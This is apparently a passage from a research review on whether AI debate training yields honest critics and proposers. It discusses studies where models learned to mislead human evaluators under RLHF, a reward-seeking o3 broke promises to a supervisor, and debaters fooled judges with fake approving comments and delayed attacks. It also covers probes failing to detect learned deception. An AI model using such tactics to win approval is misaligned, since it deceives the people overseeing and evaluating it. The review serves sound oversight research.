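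The limits on critique length also differed. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words, whereas Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words and found that critics dominated when there was no limit. The two teams' results may therefore be compatible, since in both cases a critic with plenty of room to write learned to win by means other than finding errors.

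### Learning to convince people

There was evidence before these experiments that training can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on what people approve of. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about stories and write programs.

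Human evaluators were too expensive to use during training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes to set the rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to assess each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to assess each program.

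| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought to write. Models trained on true correctness misled people much less often, so the imperfect rewards seem to have caused the misleading behavior.

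Wen and colleagues also tested whether a method for catching deliberate deception would catch misleading behavior learned through RLHF. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, this type of probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF model, an improved version did little better than guessing, possibly because the model had only learned to write programs that looked right and had no internal sign of bad intent for the probe to find.

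The reading results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

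They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected only about a third of the problems.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argued that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check it. They pointed out that debate studies also hide the story from the judge.

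But in those debates the judge could usually read verified quotations and an opposing case. More importantly, the model being trained could seldom have worked out the right answer, so it could improve its reward only by sounding right. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about debaters that can solve their problems. They are more relevant to questions that are too hard for both the debaters and the judge.

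Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a related problem in self-play with a language model as judge. Such training assumes that the judge's verdicts track correctness, and Zhou reports that this assumption fails when the judge has no reference answer.

### Learning what the grader rewards

More recent evidence comes from a much more capable model, OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, from Apollo Research and OpenAI) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards. The team used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

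The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other's reversed the two preferences. The researchers used documents rather than simply stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might treat such a statement as false or as a sign of a test.

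Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points later. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

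The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also covers harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, but its response to conflicts between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets but uncertain on others. All the evidence for it comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short.

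These results show why honest behaviour in a prompted debate is hard to interpret. A model that is honest because it expects honesty to be rewarded behaves the same as one that is honest for other reasons, until it expects something else to be rewarded. Debate training can change that expectation by rewarding a critic for attacking correct solutions.

### What carries over to a game with an opponent

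Neither Wen and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues gave the model an opponent. In debate, a proposer that has learned to seek the judge's approval still has an incentive to be right, as long as the critic can expose its mistakes. Results obtained without an opponent therefore can't show that debate training will make proposers less accurate. Debate training made proposers more accurate in the experiments of Wells and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues.

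Results from training a lone model, as Wen and colleagues did, are a better guide to the behavior of whichever debater speaks last. In a two-turn debate, no one answers the critic, so its position is much like the lone model's. In the four-turn debates used by Wells and colleagues, the proposer can answer the first critique but not the final statement, and the critic learned to agree first and attack in that final statement.

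The o3 results also raise the question of whether the proposer would make more mistakes when it answers users without a debate. This could happen if it avoids mistakes only because it expects a critic to find them. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the proposer's first answer, before any critique, but on problems very similar to those used in training. Their result does not rule out lower accuracy in settings the model can distinguish from training.

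### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues reply that a fall in judge accuracy mostly does not matter, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer. Wells and colleagues also thought such a fall might be tolerable if only the quality of proposals matters. Their results support this, since the proposer kept improving while the judge became less accurate.

The reply is weaker when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Their main reason for debate training is the concern that rewarding a model for bad behaviour, such as tampering with the tests for its code, could make it misbehave more widely. Rewarding a critic for false accusations might carry the same risk, and the misbehaviour could extend to the proposer because the two share weights.

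The critic's instructions may matter here. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers partly prevented this by changing the prompt so that it no longer conflicted with the rewarded behaviour. It might therefore be safer to tell a critic to argue one side than to tell it to be honest, as Kenton and colleagues did in most runs, and then reward it for lying. Testing the trained model's honesty outside debates would show whether the critic's habits had spread.

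The critic's honesty matters most if people use the debates after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running full debates to catch misbehaviour. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 actions are harmful, and a trained critic persuades the judge to flag 8 of them along with 40% of the harmless ones. The judge then flags 404 actions, of which only 8 are harmful. The same critic might still have been useful in training, where harmful actions only had to lose more often than harmless ones.

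### Changing the rules

Wells and colleagues suggested two changes to the game. In the first, the critic would receive a large penalty whenever the proposer showed that a criticism was spurious. But if the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, the proposer gains a reason to call sound criticisms spurious. In the second, both players would make their final statements at the same time. The critic could no longer save its attack for a moment when only it could speak, but harsh language might still sway the judge. Wells and colleagues did not know whether such changes would lead to sound rules or to a game of "whack-a-mole".

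Another option is to let the proposer speak last. In Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge, this made the proposer more accurate but did not make the debate honest.

More elaborate rules have not solved the problem either. In prover–estimator debate, one player breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The rules are meant to make honest play the best strategy at equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that trained players instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that revealed nothing useful. They concluded that good incentives at equilibrium do not ensure that gradient-based training will reach that equilibrium.

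## Whether training finds arguments that sampling would miss

Training may only raise the frequency of arguments that the starting model already writes. If so, a large enough sample from that model would include them, and best-of-N selection would give a fair preview of training. But training may also produce arguments that the starting model almost never writes. No sample of practical size would contain them, since selection makes an argument at most N times as frequent.

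Researchers have argued about this question mostly outside AI debate, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning on these problems rewards the model for correct answers rather than for persuading a judge.

### Success over many attempts

The dispute began with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

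Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set on a single attempt, and a 2% chance for each problem in the other half. After training, it solves the first half 90% of the time and never solves the second half. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model solves 99.7% of the problems and the trained model only 50%.

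Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on single attempts, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

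A derivation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) suggests why the range might narrow. Training makes a method more common if it does better than the model's average and less common if it does worse. A method that works on many problems can therefore displace a correct one that works on only a few, and the model can then no longer solve the problems that required the displaced method.

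Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark of school mathematics, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model had one for 23. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Luck therefore doesn't explain much of their result, though they left open whether far more training would change the result.

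### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues objected to the choice of problems, arguing in a post about their own experiments that the pass@k result holds only on tasks where the starting model already does well. If that model can solve nearly every problem in a few hundred attempts, there are few left that it could learn to solve through training.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports experiments with functions that transform strings of letters. A model first learned what each function did, then received rewards for predicting the result of applying one function after another. It learned combinations it had not seen in training, including chains of more than two functions. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task for which the model had only the separate skills. Ordinary training to predict the next word, on the same data, had none of these effects.

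Training seems to teach a model to combine skills when the reward depends on combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of mathematical skills, but its training problems never required both skills at once. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill alone but mostly failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues also saw models fail to combine skills after training only on separate functions.

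Debate often rewards combinations of behaviors. A useful critic has to find an error and explain it so that a weaker judge can follow. Debate can also reward harmful combinations. For example, the critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to agree first and condemn the solution at the end.

### Solutions out of reach of 1,024 samples

Most experiments cannot show whether a trained model's method is new, because nobody knows everything that was in its earlier training data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. In this language, certain strings can shrink to a single letter. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can shrink to "bc" and then to "a". The model first trained only on single steps like these. Reinforcement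 learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter, and many of the problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the output limit. To solve those, the model had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 17.5% of 80 new problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500.

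Sampling can't prove that the starting model would never find these solutions. Each of the two hardest groups had 16 problems, for a total of 16,384 attempts per group. With no successes in that many attempts, the average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,500. The experiment is therefore consistent with the view that training only reweights outputs the model could already produce. But even at that rate, 50 samples would almost never include a solution, so they would not show what training could find.

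Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a method much closer to best-of-N selection. They sampled solutions, kept the successful ones and trained the model to imitate them. At first this improved the model faster than reinforcement learning did, but it then stalled while reinforcement learning kept improving it. Imitation also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the language.

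The researchers traced the difference to the failed attempts. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm compares attempts at the same problem with one another, and changes the frequency of any feature roughly in proportion to

share of successful attempts with the feature − share of failed attempts with the feature.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes it less common. Imitation discards the failures and copies all four successes, including the two that contain the shortcut. Fine-tuning debaters on selected arguments, even over many rounds, may therefore be a poor guide to what full reinforcement learning would produce.

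The main result also held when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplified logic circuits. The researchers first taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the output limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. Every solution used a valid shortcut. In 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

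These tasks were built so that shortcuts were necessary and available, and natural arguments may not have such a neat structure. Reinforcement learning also never reliably produced shortcuts when the starting model's earlier training contained mostly isolated reductions rather than several in a row.

### Where the dispute stands

The evidence is now mixed, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports results on both sides. The researchers examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. It already solved them in 23.5% of single samples, so training had little to discover on them. But when the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They attributed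 this to a modest improvement in reasoning, on top of a larger improvement in formatting.

*Select and Improve* (2026) similarly separates choosing a strategy from improving it. In its experiments, training led the model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, and improving those strategies sometimes contributed less than choosing among them.

The gain from training also depends on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in chess, models gained more from additional reinforcement learning when they had been trained on more data beforehand. Language models trained on different amounts of mathematical text followed the same pattern. If it holds for debaters, comparing selection with training on a small model could understate the gap between the two methods on a larger one.

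When a model can already solve a problem occasionally, short training mostly changes how often it does so. Longer training on problems that reward new combinations can produce solutions that a thousand samples would miss. Existing debate experiments could resemble either case. Wells and colleagues trained for only 100 steps. Steps are not comparable across such different experiments, but a short run may end before new kinds of argument become common.

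### A judge's approval is a different target

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker. If one of 256 solutions is right, the problem counts as solved, even if a real judge would have picked a different solution. Yue and colleagues preferred pass@k to best-of-N selection because they wanted to measure what a model could solve, regardless of whether a selector would pick the right solution.

In debate, the judge both selects the arguments and determines the reward. Suppose 10% of a proposer's solutions are correct and another 1% are wrong but contain a trick that makes the judge score them higher than any correct solution. A sample of 16 contains a correct solution 81% of the time and a solution with the trick 15% of the time. A sample of 256 almost certainly contains a correct solution, but 92% of the time it also contains one with the trick, which the judge will select. Increasing the sample from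 16 to 256 therefore raises pass@k but makes the selected answer more likely to be wrong.

Trained debate could still be unsafe even if Yue and colleagues are right that training mostly brings out what the model can already do, but researchers could then find the dangerous arguments in advance by sampling enough.

In debate, a winning argument may also stop winning once the critic learns to answer it, which gives the proposer a reason to try something else. The correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same throughout training. Yue and colleagues suggested that their models may have failed to go beyond the starting model because they lacked effective exploration or repeated interaction with an environment, and contrasted them with game-playing systems, which do discover new strategies. Self-play debate is more like those games than single-player mathematics is, so the pass@k result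 may not extend to debate.

### What carries over between questions

Selection can also favour different arguments from those training favours, because it chooses separately for each question. Suppose an approving remark raises the judge's score by 0.1 on every question, and a correction for double counting raises it by 0.5 on the 2% of questions where double counting is possible. On those questions, selection favours the correction. But training responds to the average over all questions, where the remark adds 0.1 and the correction only 0.01, so it pushes ten times as hard towards the remark.

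Kenton and colleagues found evidence of this imbalance when they repeated part of their 2026 experiment with a random fifth of the training problems. They kept the other settings the same and tested the models on problems held back from training.

With rewards based on the true answers, the proposer overfit, improving faster on the training problems but doing worse on new ones. With rewards from the judge and no critic, training reward again rose faster and accuracy on new problems was again worse. But the gap in the judge's approval between training and new problems widened much less than the corresponding gap with true answers.

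Kenton and colleagues concluded that learning to convince a judge, including by exploiting it, generalises more easily than learning mathematics. They reasoned that a language-model judge may make much the same errors on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only on certain ones. They therefore warned that if the judge can be fooled on even a few questions, this might affect a model's behaviour on many others.

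Other explanations could account for part of the result. A proposer rewarded for true answers can memorise the answers to its training problems, which raises its reward only on those problems. Judge rewards also vary less than accuracy does. If a judge accepts 85% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, a 20-point drop in accuracy lowers the average reward by only 9 points, so the gap would look smaller even if the proposer had learned nothing about the judge. Kenton and colleagues wrote elsewhere in the paper that they did not yet understand why the gap was smaller with a judge. Counting how often a particular trick, such as the fake approving comments, appears on training problems and on new ones would test their explanation more directly.

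Researchers can recover some of this information from selection experiments by pooling the questions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads or declines according to its covariance with reproductive success. In a simulated training run, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. The difference between successful and failed attempts in the formula above measures this relationship between trait and success within one problem.

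A researcher with 50 scored arguments on each of many questions could calculate which traits go with high scores overall and predict which ones training would encourage first. Like selection, this method can't account for a trait that appears in none of the sampled outputs. It also describes only the next stretch of training, because the covariances between traits and scores change as the model does.

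### Varied training favours general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduced a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what earns reward and pursuing it.

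A calculation with made-up numbers shows how variety in training environments could have this effect. Suppose a specialised habit starts out 100,000 times as common as a general one. Each update in the specialised habit's own environment multiplies its weight by e^0.012, while every update in any environment multiplies the general habit's weight by e^0.010. After 2,000 updates in that one environment, the specialised habit is even further ahead than when it started. But if the 2,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own specialised habit, the general habit is strengthened 2,000 times and each specialised habit only 200 times, so the general habit ends up about 450 times as common as any specialised one.

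*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. In that model, however rare reward-seeking is at the start, it can dominate by the end if training is varied enough. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in the initial frequency of reward-seeking.

In debate, the general strategy could be good, such as testing every formula on a small case, or bad, such as writing confident accusations in bold type. The prediction doesn't conflict with the faster training that Kenton and colleagues saw on fewer problems, because they changed the number of problems of one kind, not the variety of environments. But the prediction does imply that a selection experiment on a few dozen similar questions could miss habits that a large and varied training run would favour.

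### Forecasting without training

Wells and colleagues described three kinds of experiment that try to predict training without updating any weights.

| Experiment | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run debates with the starting model and measure, for example, whether correct proposals earn more reward | The direction in which training first pushes | Any behaviour that appears later |
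| Sample repeatedly and select or reweight the results | How the starting model's existing behaviours may shift under stronger pressure | Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample |
| Improve the prompt, or show the model earlier debates and their scores | Strategies that the original prompt rarely produces | Changes specific to learning through weight updates |

They expected all three to agree about the beginning of training but did not know how well repeated sampling or prompt-based methods would predict the rest. Repeated sampling, for instance, misses behaviour that becomes likely only through many small updates.

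Besides taking baseline measurements to refine their prompts, the researchers tried including the results of earlier debates in the prompt for debaters to learn from. The debaters openly reasoned about how to persuade the judge, but the results seemed unlike what reinforcement learning would find, so the researchers went on to train the debaters.

One advantage of prompting over repeated sampling is that researchers can tell a model to use a trick and immediately see whether a new judge falls for it, even if the model would otherwise produce that trick only once in a million samples. However, this only works for tricks the researchers already know about.

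### Measuring what training has added

A direct test would be to train a debater, collect its winning arguments, and calculate how likely the starting model was to write them. Yue and colleagues did something similar with two competition mathematics problems. They generated 16 responses to each problem from a starting model and its trained version, then measured the starting model's *perplexity* on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the text is predictable to the model. The trained model's responses looked like those the starting model was most likely to write.

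However, an average over tokens can hide the one step that matters. Suppose a 300-token argument has 299 tokens to which the starting model gives a probability of 0.9 each, and one decisive token to which it gives a probability of one in a million. The argument's perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity looks ordinary even though the starting model would almost never produce the token that wins the debate.

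To tell whether sampling would miss an argument, researchers need the probability that the starting model makes that kind of argument, such as "tests the formula on a small case" or "includes fake approval from the judge", however the model words it. The probability of the exact text is not useful for this. Even if the starting model gives each token of a 150-token critique a 70% chance, it will write that exact critique only about once in 10^23 attempts.

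Researchers can use the trained model's outputs to estimate how often the starting model would produce a given argument. For each output that contains the argument, they divide its probability under the starting model by its probability under the trained model. They then add up these ratios and divide by the total number of outputs, including those without the argument. If 40% of the trained model's outputs contain the argument and the average ratio for those is 1 in 4,000, the starting model uses it about once in 10,000 outputs. A few outputs with very large ratios can make the estimate unreliable, so comparing versions saved at short intervals during training helps. The estimate will also be too low if the trained model no longer produces some of the wordings that the starting model would have used.

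If the starting model uses an argument with probability q, it takes about 0.693/q samples to have a 50% chance of finding it. The table gives the cost for one question at about one cent per sample, roughly what Arcadia Alignment paid.

| Probability under the starting model | Samples for an even chance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | $0.70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | $70 |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | $7,000 |
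| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | $700,000 |

If most winning arguments each have more than a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given sample, ordinary best-of-N experiments could have found them. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a determined team could still find them on a few important questions. If it is below 1 in a million, best-of-N selection is no longer a practical substitute for training.

The choice of starting model would affect the answer. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their debaters on speeches by a much stronger model before self-play began, so comparing the final debater with the original model would measure the effect of both stages together. The fine-tuning alone might account for any new arguments, because Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model can extend a model's range even where reinforcement learning does not.

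Researchers would also have to sort the rare arguments by whether they are sound. Sound criticisms would support the view that prompted studies understate the safety of trained debate, while arguments that fool the judge would support the view that they overstate it. The experiment could use training runs as cheap as those of Wells and colleagues.

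## Whether the opponent has to adapt, and how near training comes to equilibrium

Self-play training is harder to run than training a proposer against a frozen critic, because both sides need updates and neither should overwhelm the other. If a frozen critic worked just as well, researchers could avoid this difficulty, and prompted studies, whose critics never learn, would be missing less. Two teams reported evidence on this question in 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions.

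Arcadia Alignment found no measurable gain in proposer accuracy from optimising the critic by nested selection. Kenton and colleagues, however, concluded from training experiments that it is essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, a proposer trained against frozen critics accessed through an API did about as well as one trained with no critic, or worse.

| | Adding an ordinary critic | Optimising that critic |
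|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment (selection) | Less judge hacking on two of three task sets | No measurable gain |
| Kenton and colleagues (training) | No gain, or a loss | Less judge hacking and higher accuracy |

### Why the two results might differ

A frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as one fixed judge, though a more careful one. A proposer that trains against them for long enough can learn what gets past both. Best-of-10 selection may be too weak to show that the critic needs to improve. Arcadia Alignment suggested this explanation, and some of its results weakly support it. A few of the accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards at the strongest selection. On programming problems with rebuttals, optimising the critic seemed to help more as selection on the proposer grew stronger, though noise could account for that.

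If this explanation is right, training against a frozen critic should help at first and then fail. Kenton and colleagues published no accuracy curves for their frozen-critic runs, so readers cannot check whether accuracy rose and then fell or never rose.

The critics' instructions may matter just as much. Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade the critic to concede, but Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong solutions when working alone, 20% after a criticism and 60% after a concession. A critic that concedes on half of the wrong solutions leaves the overall rate at 40%, the same as with no critic. Training would remove the concessions and bring the rate down to 20%, but so might a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues did not report how they instructed the frozen critics.

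Arcadia Alignment's critics also had no hidden reasoning. This could explain why selecting among their critiques achieved so little, but not why frozen critics failed in training. Repeating nested selection with reasoning turned on would show how much reasoning matters.

Selection also starts over on every question, whereas a trained proposer can reuse whatever gets past one fixed critic. For example, a frozen critic that looks only for mathematical errors may never mention fake approving comments, so they keep earning reward on every problem. A co-trained critic is rewarded for telling the judge that the comments are fake, and once it does so reliably, they no longer earn the proposer reward. Kenton and colleagues' finding that judge hacking generalises easily between questions makes this explanation more plausible.

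The teams also used different models and tasks. Arcadia Alignment's judge scored programs, grid puzzles and formal proofs with a single word, while Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned at length about competition mathematics. A critic that can work through a small test case may already be good enough for many programming problems, but finding the flaw in a long mathematical solution may take more training.

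Kenton and colleagues covered the frozen critics in only one sentence, together with runs that allowed draws, and gave no figures, number of runs or model names. Freezing the critic may also have changed more than whether the opponent adapts. With a frozen critic, the whole batch can train the proposer's solutions, so the proposer may start hacking the judge sooner just because it learns faster. Co-training also gives the shared model practice at finding errors, which could make it better at solving problems even if the critic never became a tougher opponent.

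Researchers could separate these possibilities by freezing the critic from the end of a co-trained run and training a new proposer against it for the usual number of updates. If the new proposer did as well as the co-trained one, a skilled critic would be enough, even without adapting. If the new proposer improved and then began to hack the judge, the critic would have to keep adapting. Wells and colleagues trained debaters for about $250 a run, so a small version of this test would not cost much.

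For now, one sentence about preliminary runs is too little evidence to justify the word "essential". Arcadia Alignment's result is much better documented, but it concerns choosing critiques under mild pressure. Both could be right if an ordinary critic is good enough at the start of training but too weak later.

### What a critic has to add

The prompted study by Elasky and colleagues suggests when a critic that never learns can still be useful. They measured how well each critic told correct solutions from wrong ones and compared this with a judge that saw only the solution. They used macro-F1, which averages the score for identifying correct solutions and the score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also read the judges' responses to see whether the judges had done any checking of their own.

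| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Right verdicts with checking, consultancy | Right verdicts with checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

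In the first three pairs, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge's score after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the judge did less checking once it had a critic. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this did not predict success. On programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap either, which suggests that the judge needed an independent opinion rather than more text.

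The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from the effects of other differences between the models.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance. The judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. This makes the result harder to apply to training, because these critics were free to agree with the proposer, whereas a critic rewarded only for winning will learn to object every time. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. When it objects, the solution is wrong 84% of the time. If the critic always objects, the solution is wrong only 40% of the time, so the judge learns nothing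 from the objection itself and has to rely on the content of the criticism.

Training may also reduce a frozen critic's advantage over the judge. As the proposer stops making the errors the critic can detect, the remaining errors are ones both critic and judge miss. The critic could meet Elasky and colleagues' condition at the start of training but not by the end.

### Why two learners can go in circles

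Even if the critic does have to adapt, training both sides does not guarantee that they reach equilibrium. Take the earlier game in which a proposer relies on evidence or rhetoric and a critic chooses between two moves. If the proposer uses evidence with probability p and the critic plays move 1 with probability q, the proposer's win rate is

0.6 − (p − 0.6)(q − 0.5).

The equilibrium is at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. Suppose both players learn at once, each taking small steps in whichever direction helps against the opponent's current play. While the critic plays move 1 less than half the time, evidence does better, so p rises. When p passes 0.6, move 1 becomes the critic's better choice, so q rises too. When q passes 0.5, the proposer shifts back toward rhetoric. The players circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. If each step is a tenth of the slope, a lap takes about 63 steps, and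 the circle's radius doubles about every 140 steps.

The win rate hardly shows any of this. On a circle with a radius of 0.2, the proposer's use of evidence swings between 40% and 80%, but its win rate stays between 58% and 62%. A researcher could easily mistake this for noise around a stable result. At either extreme of evidence use, a critic that switched to its best response would cut the proposer's win rate to 50%.

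Over a full lap, p averages 0.6 and q averages 0.5, so the average of the players' strategies is close to equilibrium even though their current strategies are not. More generally, average play in a zero-sum game converges to equilibrium if each player's average shortfall from the best single strategy in hindsight shrinks to zero. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* discusses two earlier analyses that apply this result to debate. Both assume that there is a method for finding the best argument in a huge space and that the equilibrium answer is correct.

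The convergence result is about the average strategy over training, but developers normally keep the last version of a model. To use the result, they could save versions throughout training and pick one at random for each debate.

In debate, the critic reads the solution before it replies, so a perfect critic would never have to guess what the proposer had done. A real critic has limited skill and tends to get better at finding the kinds of errors it has seen recently. The proposer can therefore gain by switching to errors that the critic has stopped looking for.

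### Comparing saved versions

Kenton and colleagues looked for this kind of movement in a run with a 100-word limit on critiques. They had versions of the model saved throughout training play against opponents saved at the same point, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% later.

The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for roughly the first quarter. Neither improved consistently after that. Win rates were fairly stable beyond the 40% point, when proposer accuracy also levelled off, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

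This is good evidence that the players had stopped improving against each other, but it does not measure exploitability, which depends on the best possible opponent. The opponents came from the same run and had learned from almost the same debates. If none of them had discovered a devastating criticism, matches between them could not reveal it.

Matches between nearby versions may not reveal a cycle. Suppose one cycle in the evidence-and-rhetoric game takes half of the training run. Replacing the critic with the version from 5% later in the run changes the win rate by less than 2.5 percentage points, while a best response can change it by about 10. Matches between versions half a cycle apart would be more informative, and researchers who have saved those versions can run the matches without more training.

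A program that trains against versions of itself can miss large weaknesses. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against that copy, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without fixing the weakness.

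An exploitability test would freeze the debate-trained proposer and reward a new critic only for winning. If that critic won much more often, researchers would have to find out whether it had exposed real errors or fooled the judge. The closest thing to this test in debate is Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen proposer, but that proposer was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than one they had trained by debate.

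### What theory now asks of training

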